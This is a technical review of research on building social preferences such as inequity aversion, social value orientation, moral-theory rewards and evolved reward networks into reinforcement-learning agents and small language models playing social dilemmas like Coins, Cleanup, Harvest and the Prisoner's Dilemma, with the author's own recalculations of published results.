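A 45-degree target did much better in Coins, a two-player game. As in Unfair Coins, a player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), pairs of agents with a 0-degree target grabbed every coin and earned about zero between them. Pairs with a 45-degree target learned more slowly, but came to leave each other's coins alone. Coins may suit this target better than Cleanup because taking the other player's coin immediately opens a three-point gap, while neglecting the river in Cleanup hurts everyone much later.

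The researchers then had 501 people play Coins with these agents. To vary skill separately from motive, they gave each action by half of the agents a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one. In the first two studies, 200 people played one-minute games with all four types of agent, rated each for warmth and competence, and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people each played once with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

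People rated the 45-degree agents as much warmer and preferred them. Their ratings of warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than the points they had scored with each agent did. When they had a real choice of partner, the ratings accounted for about 24% of the variation in their choices, while their scores accounted for about 10%. Each extra point of perceived warmth, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again.

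In the first two studies, people tended to prefer the agent they considered less competent. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it wasted half its moves and so took fewer of their coins. Some participants wrote that they felt guilty about taking points from the kinder agents. One wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

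These results give designers a practical reason to build in a social preference, since people are more willing to play with agents that have one. However, the results concern how people interpret an agent's behaviour. Players could not tell whether an agent had a built-in preference or had learned to leave their coins alone for some other reason.

### Altruism and fairness in one formula

The altruists in HarvestPatch produced a lot but shared it badly, while the 45-degree agents shared well but produced little. Wei and colleagues designed their formula to achieve both high production and fair sharing. After a parameter sweep, they gave an agent's own return a weight of 0.3 and its partner's a weight of 0.7 in both games. They set ρ, where lower values mean a stronger preference for fairness, to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest.

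These choices have different effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the Harvest setting, an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2.76, compared with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperation is dominant. With the Cleanup setting, it gets only 0.84, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Neither calculation is in the paper. The settings chosen in the sweep were therefore not simply those that remove the dilemma in a single round.

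In the harder version of Cleanup, with its unreliable cleaning beam, the pairs gave these results:

| Reward | Collective return per step | Equality | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The last column is 1 if both agents clean equally often and 0 if one does all the cleaning. Pairs trained on the average of both rewards cleaned almost as much in total as pairs with the combined formula, but one agent did all of it and the other ate nearly all the apples. The combined formula also did best in Harvest, with a return of 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for the average reward. Each of these figures comes from one training run.

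Wei and colleagues also varied the weight and ρ separately. In Cleanup, making agents less selfish increased the amount of cleaning, while making them fairer left the amount about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. When agents gave their own return very little weight, equality fell sharply, much as it had among McKee's altruists. In Harvest, equality was easy to achieve, and altruism had most of the effect. A preference for fairness helped there only when it was extreme, and even then it did not fully prevent overharvesting.

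The comparison with inequity aversion may not be entirely fair. Wei and colleagues describe the inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards from the previous time step and don't mention reward traces, whereas agents with the combined formula compared whole future returns.

### Rewards based on moral theories

All the agents so far kept some interest in their own reward or in its share of the total. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the game's payoffs altogether with rewards meant to represent moral theories:

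- A utilitarian agent receives the sum of both players' payoffs.
- A deontological agent, which stands for the ethics of duty, loses 5 if it defects against a player who cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise it receives 0.
- Two agents represent virtue ethics. The equality agent receives 1 minus the gap between the two payoffs divided by their sum, and the kindness agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates.
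- A fifth agent gives equal weight to equality and kindness.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma paid 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 1 when one player exploited the other. The theories turn it into very different games:

| Agent's move | Other's move | Given payoff | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
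| Cooperate | Defect | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperation is the dominant strategy for the utilitarian and kindness agents. The equality agent does best by matching the other player, and it gets the same reward whether both cooperate or both defect.

Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds, seeing only the previous round's moves, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed-virtue agents always ended up cooperating with one another. They also cooperated with a selfish learner, which exploited them every time. Being exploited still gives a utilitarian agent a higher reward (5) than defecting would (4).

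Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs. They did so in 40% of runs in a game of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, and in 48% in a Stag Hunt. They even achieved less equality than the other moral agents, because they sometimes exploited a cooperating partner.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, and report that equality agents cooperated fully after longer training. That explains why they stopped exploiting cooperators. But two equality agents that defect against each other already receive the highest possible reward, so the reward does not cause any later switch to cooperation. The 45-degree populations in Cleanup had the same problem.

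The deontological agent's behaviour is similarly puzzling. It kept cooperating with selfish learners that always defected, even though its rule allows it to defect against a defector. Its reward doesn't favour cooperation in that situation, since both moves earn 0, so the behaviour must come from how the agent learns, for example how it breaks ties.

Whether the agents cooperated depended on both the choice of theory and the formula used to express it. Four of the five rewards led to the same behaviour because the researchers had translated each theory into a formula that favours cooperation. They note that a different norm, such as one that requires punishing defectors, might produce different behaviour. A utilitarian might also object that maximising the total doesn't require letting a selfish player win every round if resisting would teach that player to cooperate.

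### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used the utilitarian and deontological rewards to train Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters. The model read a description of a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, along with both players' last moves, and answered "action1" or "action2". The researchers prompted it to choose the move that would score the most points, but trained it on the moral reward. Its opponent was either another learning model or tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move.

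The model trained with the utilitarian reward learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent, and the one trained with the deontological reward almost never defected against a cooperator. A model trained on the game's own points learned to defect, but it mostly stopped after the researchers switched it to a moral reward halfway through training.

Defecting worked against the model's own interest, because always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round after the first, while always cooperating earns 3. The training seems to have rewarded each move only for its immediate points. Rewarding a selfish model for later points as well could therefore have produced some of the moral reward's effect.

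The researchers then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the actions. The deontological model kept to its rule in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting would have given a higher total. Although its reward was utilitarian, it had learned to cooperate, because cooperating always gave the higher total in the one game it trained on. When the researchers reused the original action names with their meanings swapped, the models' behaviour changed, which shows that what they had learned was partly tied to the words.

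A designer needs to know what both players received to compute the utilitarian reward, but only the other player's last move to apply the deontological rule.

Training on written dilemmas also gives uneven results. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models towards utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, then scored how well their decisions matched the chosen theory on unfamiliar dilemmas. It reports that the utilitarian score rose from about 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological score from about 0.21 to 0.66, while virtue ethics remained difficult. A formula like the sum of payoffs is easier to turn into a reward than a description of good character.

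*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) leaves still less for the model to discover. The paper takes two utility functions from economics, one for a purely self-interested player and one for "homo moralis", who also gives weight to how things would go if everyone acted the same way. It calculates the best move under each function in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to reproduce those moves rather than find them by trial and error.

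More surprisingly, a moral reward can change behaviour far from the game. In *Pedagogical Games*, a language model trained only on numerical games without moral language took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell after training on repeated public goods games but not on two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. The designers wrote the moral reward in each case, so the difference came from the choice of game.

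## Experiments with unequal agents and hidden rewards

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both compare one agent's rewards with another's. The comparison makes sense only if a point of reward means the same thing for both agents, and it is possible only if each agent can see the others' rewards. Two studies from 2026 drop these assumptions. Demir and colleagues gave some agents larger rewards than others, and Mohamed and colleagues hid the agents' rewards from one another. The original reward terms had problems in both studies, and to fix them the designers had to decide what should count as fair.

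### Unequal pay in Coins and Harvest

Demir and colleagues used Coins with two agents and Harvest with ten. A standard agent earns 1 for each coin or apple. In the unequal versions, half the agents earn 0.5 and half earn 1.5. In unequal Coins, the high earner also loses 3 when the other player takes one of its coins, while the low earner loses 1. In their version of Harvest, the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward.

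In Coins, selfish learners took every coin they could reach and averaged about zero reward. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though the high earner cooperated less. Social value orientation helped only a little.

Collective return is a poor measure of cooperation in this version of Coins. When the low earner takes one of its own coins, the group gains 0.5. When the high earner takes that coin instead, it gains 1.5 and the low earner loses 1, so the group still gains 0.5. (This calculation is not in the paper.) A high earner that took every coin would produce the same total as two agents that each took only their own coins. Demir and colleagues count this as defection because they define cooperation as leaving the other player's coins alone.

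In Harvest, the low earners with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. Suppose all ten agents ate at the same rate, one apple every ten steps. A low earner would get a reward of 0.05 per step from its apples. With the study's weights and trace decay, its penalty for earning less than others would be at least 1.5 per step, about 30 times as much.

Demir and colleagues blame the size of this penalty. But every extra apple narrows the gap and so reduces the penalty, which means standing still is not the best response. The low earners more likely failed to learn which actions helped, since most of the penalty was outside their control.

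With social value orientation and a 45-degree target, the low earners attacked the high earners. If everyone ate equally often, a low earner's angle would be about 65 degrees and a high earner's about 32. A low earner can move its angle closer to 45 degrees by eating more or by knocking a high earner out of play. With the decay used in the study, the victim's reward trace falls by about 94% in 25 steps. Both types fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer from this that the low earners were aiming at the high earners.

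When five of the ten agents had a wider beam, inequity aversion did better than selfish learning but widened the gap in returns between those five and the others.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal sentences

Demir and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma to explain the problem, with years in prison as the payoffs. The second player has a prior conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens.

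| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player saves a year in prison by defecting, as in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But the second player is worse off than the first in every cell, even when exploiting the first. An agent that judged cooperation by who earned more would then mistake the exploited player for the exploiter.

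The paper doesn't work out how inequity aversion affects this game, but the effect follows from the formula. The first player is always ahead, so only β matters for that player. Defecting widens the gap by three years, so cooperation becomes dominant once β is above 1/3. The second player is always behind, so only α matters. Defecting narrows the gap by three years, which raises the gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α. With β above 1/3, the only equilibrium is for the first player to cooperate while the second defects, so the fairness term replaces mutual defection with exploitation of the first player.

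The proposed fix rescales each player's outcomes separately, subtracting that player's worst outcome and dividing by the difference between their best and worst outcomes. For the first player, a one-year sentence becomes (−1 + 3)/3, or 0.67. For the second, a six-year sentence becomes (−6 + 8)/3, which is also 0.67.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
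| **First defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The method uses these scaled values only for the comparison and leaves the player's own reward unchanged. Mutual cooperation now carries no penalty, and either player loses β by exploiting the other. When β is above 1, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one, as it does when inequity-averse players have equal payoffs.

A long game has no table of outcomes to scale, so each agent uses the highest and lowest values its own reward trace e has reached so far:

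ê = (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

This range describes what an agent has experienced, which may be much less than it could achieve. If rivals have always kept an agent away from the apples, its maximum is low, and a small harvest counts as doing well.

### What the scaling treats as equal

After scaling, one year in prison for the first player and six for the second count as equal. That may be reasonable if the prior conviction justifies the longer sentence, but if a judge added the five years out of prejudice, the scaling hides the injustice. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide which differences between agents are legitimate.

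Economists and philosophers call this kind of scaling the zero-one rule. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare it with several rivals in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They quote Amartya Sen's 1970 objection that other rules treat people just as symmetrically. One could, for example, set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and the sum of their utilities over all outcomes to 1. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to equalise the variance of each person's utilities, which they think comes closest to giving everyone an equal say.

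They also separate three possible purposes for such a rule. It might express a factual claim that people's best outcomes are equally good for them. It might be a fairness rule that deliberately overrides real differences, for instance to stop one person with extremely strong preferences from dominating. Or it might provide a common scale where no true comparison exists. Years in prison are already a common unit, so the scaling in Demir and colleagues' example looks most like a fairness rule.

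*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a practical argument for scaling, which is that it prevents people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. Critics point to cases where scaling gives the wrong answer. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, Sevilla (2009) imagines two people who both have their most preferred option, although one is depressed and the other is happy. The zero-one rule has to count them as equally well off. In Harvest, it likewise counts a low earner and a high earner as equally well off when each is at its personal best, though the high earner may be getting three times as much.

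The scale also depends on outcomes that nobody wants. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing them changes the result, a point that goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1951. Suppose the prisoners could also end up with sentences of 3 and 13 years, which is worse for both than mutual cooperation. The second player's range would grow from 3 years to 8, so a six-year sentence would score 0.88 against the first player's 0.67. An inequity-averse second player would then incur a penalty for being ahead, even though it serves five years more than the first. Since agents' ranges come from experience, one very bad stretch early in training could distort later comparisons in the same way.

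An alternative is to measure everyone's utility in units of a shared good, as *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) does. In Harvest the obvious unit is an apple. The choice of unit matters a great deal, as a simple case shows. Suppose one low earner and one high earner have 100 apples to divide:

| Aim | Low earner | High earner | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 75 apples, reward 37.5 | 25 apples, reward 37.5 | 75 |
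| Equal apples | 50 apples, reward 25 | 50 apples, reward 75 | 100 |
| Highest total | 0 apples, reward 0 | 100 apples, reward 150 | 150 |

The original inequity-aversion term favours the top row. Scaling favours the middle row if each agent's range runs from no apples to all of them. A utilitarian would choose the bottom row. Learning can help agents reach one of these divisions, but the designer has to choose which one to aim for.

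### Who should bear more duty

Demir and colleagues also argue that agents with more influence should meet a higher standard, and they compare this to progressive taxation. They multiply each agent's social weights by a number φ, which they set by hand:

| Game and preference | φ for low earners | φ for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, inequity aversion | 4 | 12 |
| Coins, social value orientation | 2 | 6 |
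| Harvest, inequity aversion | 4 | 6 |
| Harvest, social value orientation | 1 | 1.5 |

High earners get three times as much reward per item as low earners in both games. Their duty is three times as large in Coins but only one and a half times as large in Harvest, and no stated principle connects the reward to the duty. The researchers suggest that future agents could learn these numbers, though someone would still have to choose the learning objective.

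Under inequity aversion, φ multiplies both α and β. A high earner in Harvest therefore has a stronger penalty for being ahead than a low earner does, which fits the idea of responsibility. It also has a stronger penalty for being behind (18 versus 12), which gives it more reason to attack anyone who overtakes it.

The third part of the repair limits what agents know. An agent learns the scaled traces of the agents within view and receives their latest estimates of the other agents' traces, rather than seeing every trace at every step.

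With all three changes, both agents in Coins soon took only their own coins. In Harvest, the low earners resumed harvesting under inequity aversion and no longer singled out high earners under social value orientation. The modified agents also cooperated more when their abilities were unequal.

These results support the claim that raw comparisons cause problems, but they don't show which of the three changes fixed them, because Demir and colleagues tested the changes only together. The repaired agents also had stronger preferences in some cases. In Coins, the high earner's weight on its target angle was six times the weight in the unrepaired version, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger preference rather than a fairer comparison. Training agents with the new weights but the old comparison would have helped separate the two effects.

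### Estimating rewards from an agent's own experience

Demir and colleagues' agents still tell one another how well they are doing, but in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, an agent never receives another agent's reward. Instead, it learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observes and does, then estimates the other agents' rewards by applying the model to their observations and actions. The researchers call these estimates self-referenced. An agent that has eaten apples can thus recognise when another agent has just earned a reward.

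The estimates replace the true rewards in three social preferences: inequity aversion, social value orientation, and a simple benevolence that adds a multiple of the others' average outcome. The designer can put the preference into the agent's reward or use it to weight the policy update, the step in which training makes actions more or less likely. Some versions also add the future return that the agent would expect in the other's position, so an agent that has just cleaned the river gets credit for the apples that will grow.

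This method hides rewards, but during training each agent receives everyone's observations and actions, and in the main experiments it sees the whole map. The agents also earn rewards for the same events, so a model of one agent's reward can work for another.

Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings using three training runs per candidate, then trained each chosen setting eight more times from new random starting points. All the results below come from these held-out runs. In Cleanup with five agents, they were:

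| Preference | Rewards compared | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolence | True | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Benevolence, in the reward | Estimated | 1,512 | 85 | 0 |
| Benevolence, in the policy update | Estimated | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
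| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Estimated | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

In the most productive groups, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Nash welfare was nearly four times as high in the groups that used inequity aversion with estimated rewards. Agents in these groups ate about equally, although the two poorest still did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an even split.

Hiding the rewards did not by itself make the agents fairer. Benevolent agents still divided into eaters and cleaners when their reward used estimates instead of true rewards. The look-ahead roughly doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents, so without it, those with estimated rewards would have produced fewer apples than those with true rewards. The gap between 1,353 and 964 is therefore due at least as much to the look-ahead as to the hidden rewards.

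### Fairness over repeated episodes

In a smaller game, Escape Room, a fair outcome within one episode is impossible. Five agents can each wait, pull a lever and lose 1, or go to a door. If at least three pull at the same step, every agent at the door gains 10. The best total reward is 17, when three agents lose 1 each and two gain 10 each. Selfish learners never learned to open the door. Several groups with social preferences reached 17, with both true and estimated rewards, but the same three agents took the loss in every episode.

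Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes, so that further gains were worth less to agents that had been ahead. For the inequity-averse agents, the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode, while the total fell to 13.1. The agents shared the burden but didn't learn to take turns, and the record didn't indicate whose turn it was. Exactly three of them pulled at the first step in only 18% of episodes, the rate that independent random choices would produce.

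### Inequity aversion in Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is a version of Harvest, here with seven agents and a fining beam. The held-out results were much less favourable to inequity aversion:

| Preference | Rewards compared | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 211 | 30 | 28 |
| Own reward rescaled | None | 302 | 42 | 31 |
| Benevolence | True | 657 | 6 | 1 |
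| Social value orientation | True | 744 | 27 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | True | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 |
| Benevolence, in the policy update | Estimated | 416 | 36 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion with look-ahead | Estimated | 271 | 15 | 0.3 |

A group's total can fall below zero only if agents fine one another, and an average of −1,935 means at least 38 hits per episode. But this average is misleading. Its 95% interval is ±4,576, which is almost exactly what eight runs would give if seven ended near zero and one lost about 15,500. This reconstruction is not in the paper. Most groups therefore probably harvested next to nothing, and the huge loss probably came from one run of constant fining. Both outcomes are worse than selfish learning. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the penalty for being behind helped agents preserve the apples.

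The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards avoided this collapse, but their settings included a weaker penalty for being behind, which gave them less reason to fire whether or not they could see the true rewards. With nine agents, they also collapsed, to −5,735.

Benevolent agents with true rewards produced far more than selfish ones, but one agent ate about 560 of their 657 apples. Agents with no concern for others achieved the highest Nash welfare. They used social value orientation at an angle of 0 degrees, which only adds a multiple of their own recent rewards. Mohamed and colleagues included them to test whether a social term might help just by rescaling an agent's own reward. In this game it apparently can, so higher Nash welfare alone does not show that a social preference worked.

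### How the selection measure picks the winner

Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 settings for Cleanup with five agents. They picked one best setting by collective return and another by Nash welfare, both times favouring settings that did well consistently across the tuning runs.

| Agents | Best by collective return | Best by Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benevolence, true rewards: 1,010 apples, Nash welfare 62 | Benevolence, estimated rewards: 768 apples, Nash welfare 246 |
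| 5 | Social value orientation, true rewards: 1,405 apples, Nash welfare 65 | Inequity aversion, estimated rewards: 1,353 apples, Nash welfare 270 |
| 7 | Benevolence, true rewards: 2,609 apples, Nash welfare 80 | Benevolence, estimated rewards: 1,953 apples, Nash welfare 199 |

Groups collected the most apples when agents could see one another's rewards, but hiding the rewards made the group more balanced. Hiding them reduced the harvest by only 4% with five agents, but by about a quarter with three or seven.

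The designer's values thus enter twice, first in the formula that agents maximise and again in the measure used to choose which version of the formula to keep. A report that described only the winning agents' behaviour would leave out the second choice. If a designer picks the settings with the highest Nash welfare, we should expect the winning agents to share.

The ranking is also less certain than it appears in the table. In three-agent Cleanup, inequity aversion with true rewards had a Nash welfare of 265 in the held-out runs, compared with 246 for the method that scored best in the tuning runs. For social value orientation with five agents, the setting chosen for Nash welfare later produced more apples (1,710) than the one chosen for collective return (1,405). Three tuning runs are too few to separate close results, but the difference between a Nash welfare of 65 and one of 270 is large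 enough to hold despite the small number of runs.

### Partial views and different values

When Mohamed and colleagues restored the original Cleanup's limited view and retuned the agents, their fairest method, which combined inequity aversion with estimated rewards and the look-ahead, earned nothing unless the agents also had a memory. The agents still estimated others' rewards accurately, with a correlation of at least 0.98. The look-ahead caused the failure, because it required an agent to judge the prospects of a position from a part of the map that it might never have seen. It also reduced the harvest of agents that knew the true rewards from 573 apples to none.

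Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still produced about 1,280 apples, and 1,725 when they also had a memory. The best way to build in a social preference therefore depends on what agents can see as well as on the game.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents with different tastes by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Cleanup and 1 to the rest. An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own experience can't detect this difference, because it values everyone's apples as it values its own. In effect, it compares numbers of apples rather than rewards. The groups with estimated rewards still shared more evenly than those with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true rewards.

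Under every method, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they ended with roughly twice the reward, even in groups that could see the true rewards. Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. Equalizing rewards would require the high-value agents to eat fewer apples than the others, while maximizing the total reward would require them to eat more. With a fixed harvest, maximizing Nash welfare would favor neither, because doubling one agent's values multiplies the score of every division by nearly the same factor.

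This experiment can't show whether agents misjudge others' rewards by assuming they match their own, since the agents that could see the difference in rewards didn't act on it. Mohamed and colleagues reused the settings they chose when all apples were worth the same, which for inequity aversion with true rewards meant a weak penalty for being ahead. A better test would start with agents that respond to the difference when they can see it, and then hide the rewards. Agents that earn rewards for entirely different events would be a harder case, because a model of one agent's rewards would give no basis for estimating another's.

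## Experiments that evolve the social preference

In all the experiments described so far, designers chose the social preference, either directly or by parameter sweep. Wang and colleagues let the reward term evolve instead. In Cleanup, cooperation did not evolve when each agent's reward term spread according to that agent's own success, but it did when the researchers grouped cooperators together or selected reward terms by how well the whole group did. Economists had already reached similar conclusions in theoretical models of how preferences evolve.

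### A reward term that evolves

Each agent learns quickly from the game's rewards plus an intrinsic reward, while mutation and selection slowly change the rule that produces the intrinsic reward.

This rule is a small neural network, the reward network. Its inputs are the reward traces of all five players, with the agent's own trace always in first place. The network has two units. Each multiplies the traces by a set of weights, adds them up together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The intrinsic reward is

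u = v₁ · max(w₁ · e + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂ · e + b₂, 0)

where e stands for the five traces, w₁ and w₂ for the two sets of five weights, b₁ and b₂ for the constants, and v₁ and v₂ for the weights on the two units. Evolution therefore has 14 numbers to set, compared with two in inequity aversion. A network like this can penalise an agent for being ahead of the others' average or behind it. It can't compare the agent with every other player separately, as inequity aversion does, because that would take more than two units.

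The population had 50 agents. Five played in each episode, and 500 episodes ran in parallel. An agent's fitness was a running average over roughly its last thousand episodes. The program replaced less fit agents' settings with copies of fitter agents', and occasional mutations moved a reward weight up or down by 0.1. Agents also inherited learned policies, which doesn't happen in biological evolution.

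### Which kinds of selection worked

The researchers varied who had a reward network, who played with whom, and whose return decided which networks spread:

| Reward network | Partners | Return that counts as the network's fitness | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Sorted by cooperativeness | None | No better |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
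| One per agent | Sorted by cooperativeness | The agent's own | Very high in both games |
| One for the whole group | Random | The group's total | About as high as with sorting |

A reward network that makes an agent clean the river helps everyone in the episode, but the players who stay in the orchard gain the most. When partners are random, selecting networks by individual return therefore favours those of free riders.

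Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank in the same game. In Cleanup, the rank depended on how many steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it depended on how far the agent's return fell below the group's average, so an agent that earned little because it played badly would also have counted as a cooperator.

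Sorting did not help agents without a reward network. These agents still learned only from their own apples, and presumably learned to leave the river before selection could favor staying there.

In the last condition, all five players in an episode received the same reward network but kept their own policies. Evolution selected policies by individual return and reward networks by the group's total return. Even with random partners, these groups did about as well as agents with the hand-written inequity aversion reward from 2018.

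Sharing the network and selecting it by the group's total may look like two separate interventions, but they come to the same thing. If all five players use one network, the average return of its users is simply the group's total divided by five. A network that only ever plays alongside copies of itself can't gain by exploiting the others. (This observation is not in the paper.)

The differences between conditions were large, but the published error ranges cover only the variation between agents within a population. They don't show how much the results would change if evolution were rerun from scratch.

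When Wang and colleagues gave shared networks each player's expected future reward instead of its reward trace, the groups did better than groups with no network, but they were less stable and generally did worse than groups whose networks received the traces. This is probably because agents have to learn to predict their rewards before such a network is useful.

### What the evolved networks rewarded

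The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, the weight on one of the two units fell to nearly zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that a simple rule was enough there, with agents finding it rewarding when others receive rewards. In Harvest, the two weights, v₁ and v₂, became large and had opposite signs. They suggest that Harvest needed a more complex rule to keep agents from overharvesting.

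The paper relates v₁ and v₂ to the two weights of inequity aversion, but the evolved networks seem to have rewarded something else. The weights on the traces were mostly arbitrary but positive. To detect inequality, a unit needs a positive weight on one player's trace and a negative weight on another's, so that it responds to the difference. A unit with only positive weights responds to how much the whole group has recently eaten. Two such units with opposite signs could make the reward rise with the group's consumption up to a point and then fall, which would suit a game where the danger is eating too fast. On this interpretation, which is not the paper's, selection by the group's total produced a concern for that total rather than a dislike of inequality.

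The shared-network groups divided the apples very evenly in Harvest, although nobody had selected for equality. But selfish learners also share fairly evenly in that kind of game, as McKee and colleagues' selfish populations did in HarvestPatch. Equality was lower and less stable in Cleanup, where free riding makes it harder to achieve, even when the groups produced a lot.

### The choice that remained

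With evolution, the researchers did not have to choose α and β, but their assumptions still entered through the process that selects the agents' reward, and their design of that process decided whether cooperation would evolve. They had to know what cooperation looks like in each game to write the sorting rule, while selecting shared networks meant deciding that the group's total return should increase. The shared-network experiment resembles an automated parameter sweep over 14 numbers, with collective return as the measure of success.

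Wang and colleagues reply that both conditions occur in nature. In fire ants, biologists have found "green beard" genes, which lead their carriers to favour one another. Free-living slime mould cells join together to build a stalk that spreads their spores, and bacteria take in plasmids, pieces of DNA from their surroundings that can carry genes for cooperation. Among people, the shared reward network could stand for a cultural norm, which spreads because the groups that hold it do well. The researchers concede that honest signals of cooperativeness can't explain cooperation in all species. They also concede that their shared networks differ from ordinary group selection because the pairing of policies and networks keeps changing.

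The reply shows that cooperative preferences could evolve without a designer, but not that natural conditions are strong enough to produce them, because all the players in a group always shared the same network. Wang and colleagues did not test groups in which only some players, say three of the five, shared one.

### Preferences that others can see

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes evolution and learning as feedback loops that follow similar equations, in which whatever has the highest payoff becomes more common. Without some additional mechanism, both move from cooperation to defection, so adding evolution to learning doesn't by itself make cooperation more likely.

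Economists have studied such mechanisms since 1992, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In their model, people choose rationally given their preferences, but the game's material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Wang and colleagues' experiment has the same two levels, with learning in place of rational choice. Assuming that players know each other's preferences, Güth and Yaari found that a preference for reciprocity could be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of people with a different preference could not do better and take over.

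The ultimatum game illustrates why this assumption matters. If the proposer can see α, it has to offer a third of the money to a responder with an α of 1 to avoid a rejection, but can offer next to nothing to one with an α of 0, so disliking being behind earns the responder money. If the proposer can't see α, both responders get the same offer, and the one with the higher α can only lose money by rejecting it.

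In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya worked out the general case for people who meet at random. If people can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. If preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium (one where any player who alone switched strategy would do worse) is stable.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection is stable when preferences are hidden. When preferences are visible, a few newcomers who cooperate only with their own kind can invade a population of defectors. They get 3 from one another and 1 from everyone else, while the defectors always get 1.

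Dekel and his co-authors also found that even a very small chance of seeing the other player's preferences clearly can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this requires an informative signal. If the signal reveals almost nothing about the other player, all strict equilibria remain stable, however often players receive it.

Agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment saw one another's rewards but not one another's reward networks. When partners were random and each agent had its own network, roughly selfish behaviour evolved, as the theory of hidden preferences would predict. The theory matches the experiment only loosely, since it covers two players who each choose once, while an agent in a 1,000-step episode can partly reveal its preferences through its behaviour.

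### Which half of inequity aversion evolves

*Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2005) models how inequity aversion evolves among players who can see each other's preferences and who play a mixture of ultimatum and dictator games. If the two kinds of aversion can evolve separately, the dislike of earning less than the other player grows until proposers in the ultimatum game offer an equal split. The dislike of earning more stays too weak to affect behaviour, because dictators who give money away earn less than those who keep it.

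If the same weight has to apply in both ultimatum and dictator games, the outcome depends on the mix of games and on how discomfort grows with the payoff gap. In one version, dictators give something away only if more than about 80% of the games are ultimatum games. Güth and Napel also added a third player who can neither make nor reject an offer. The other two end up splitting the money equally and leaving the third nothing.

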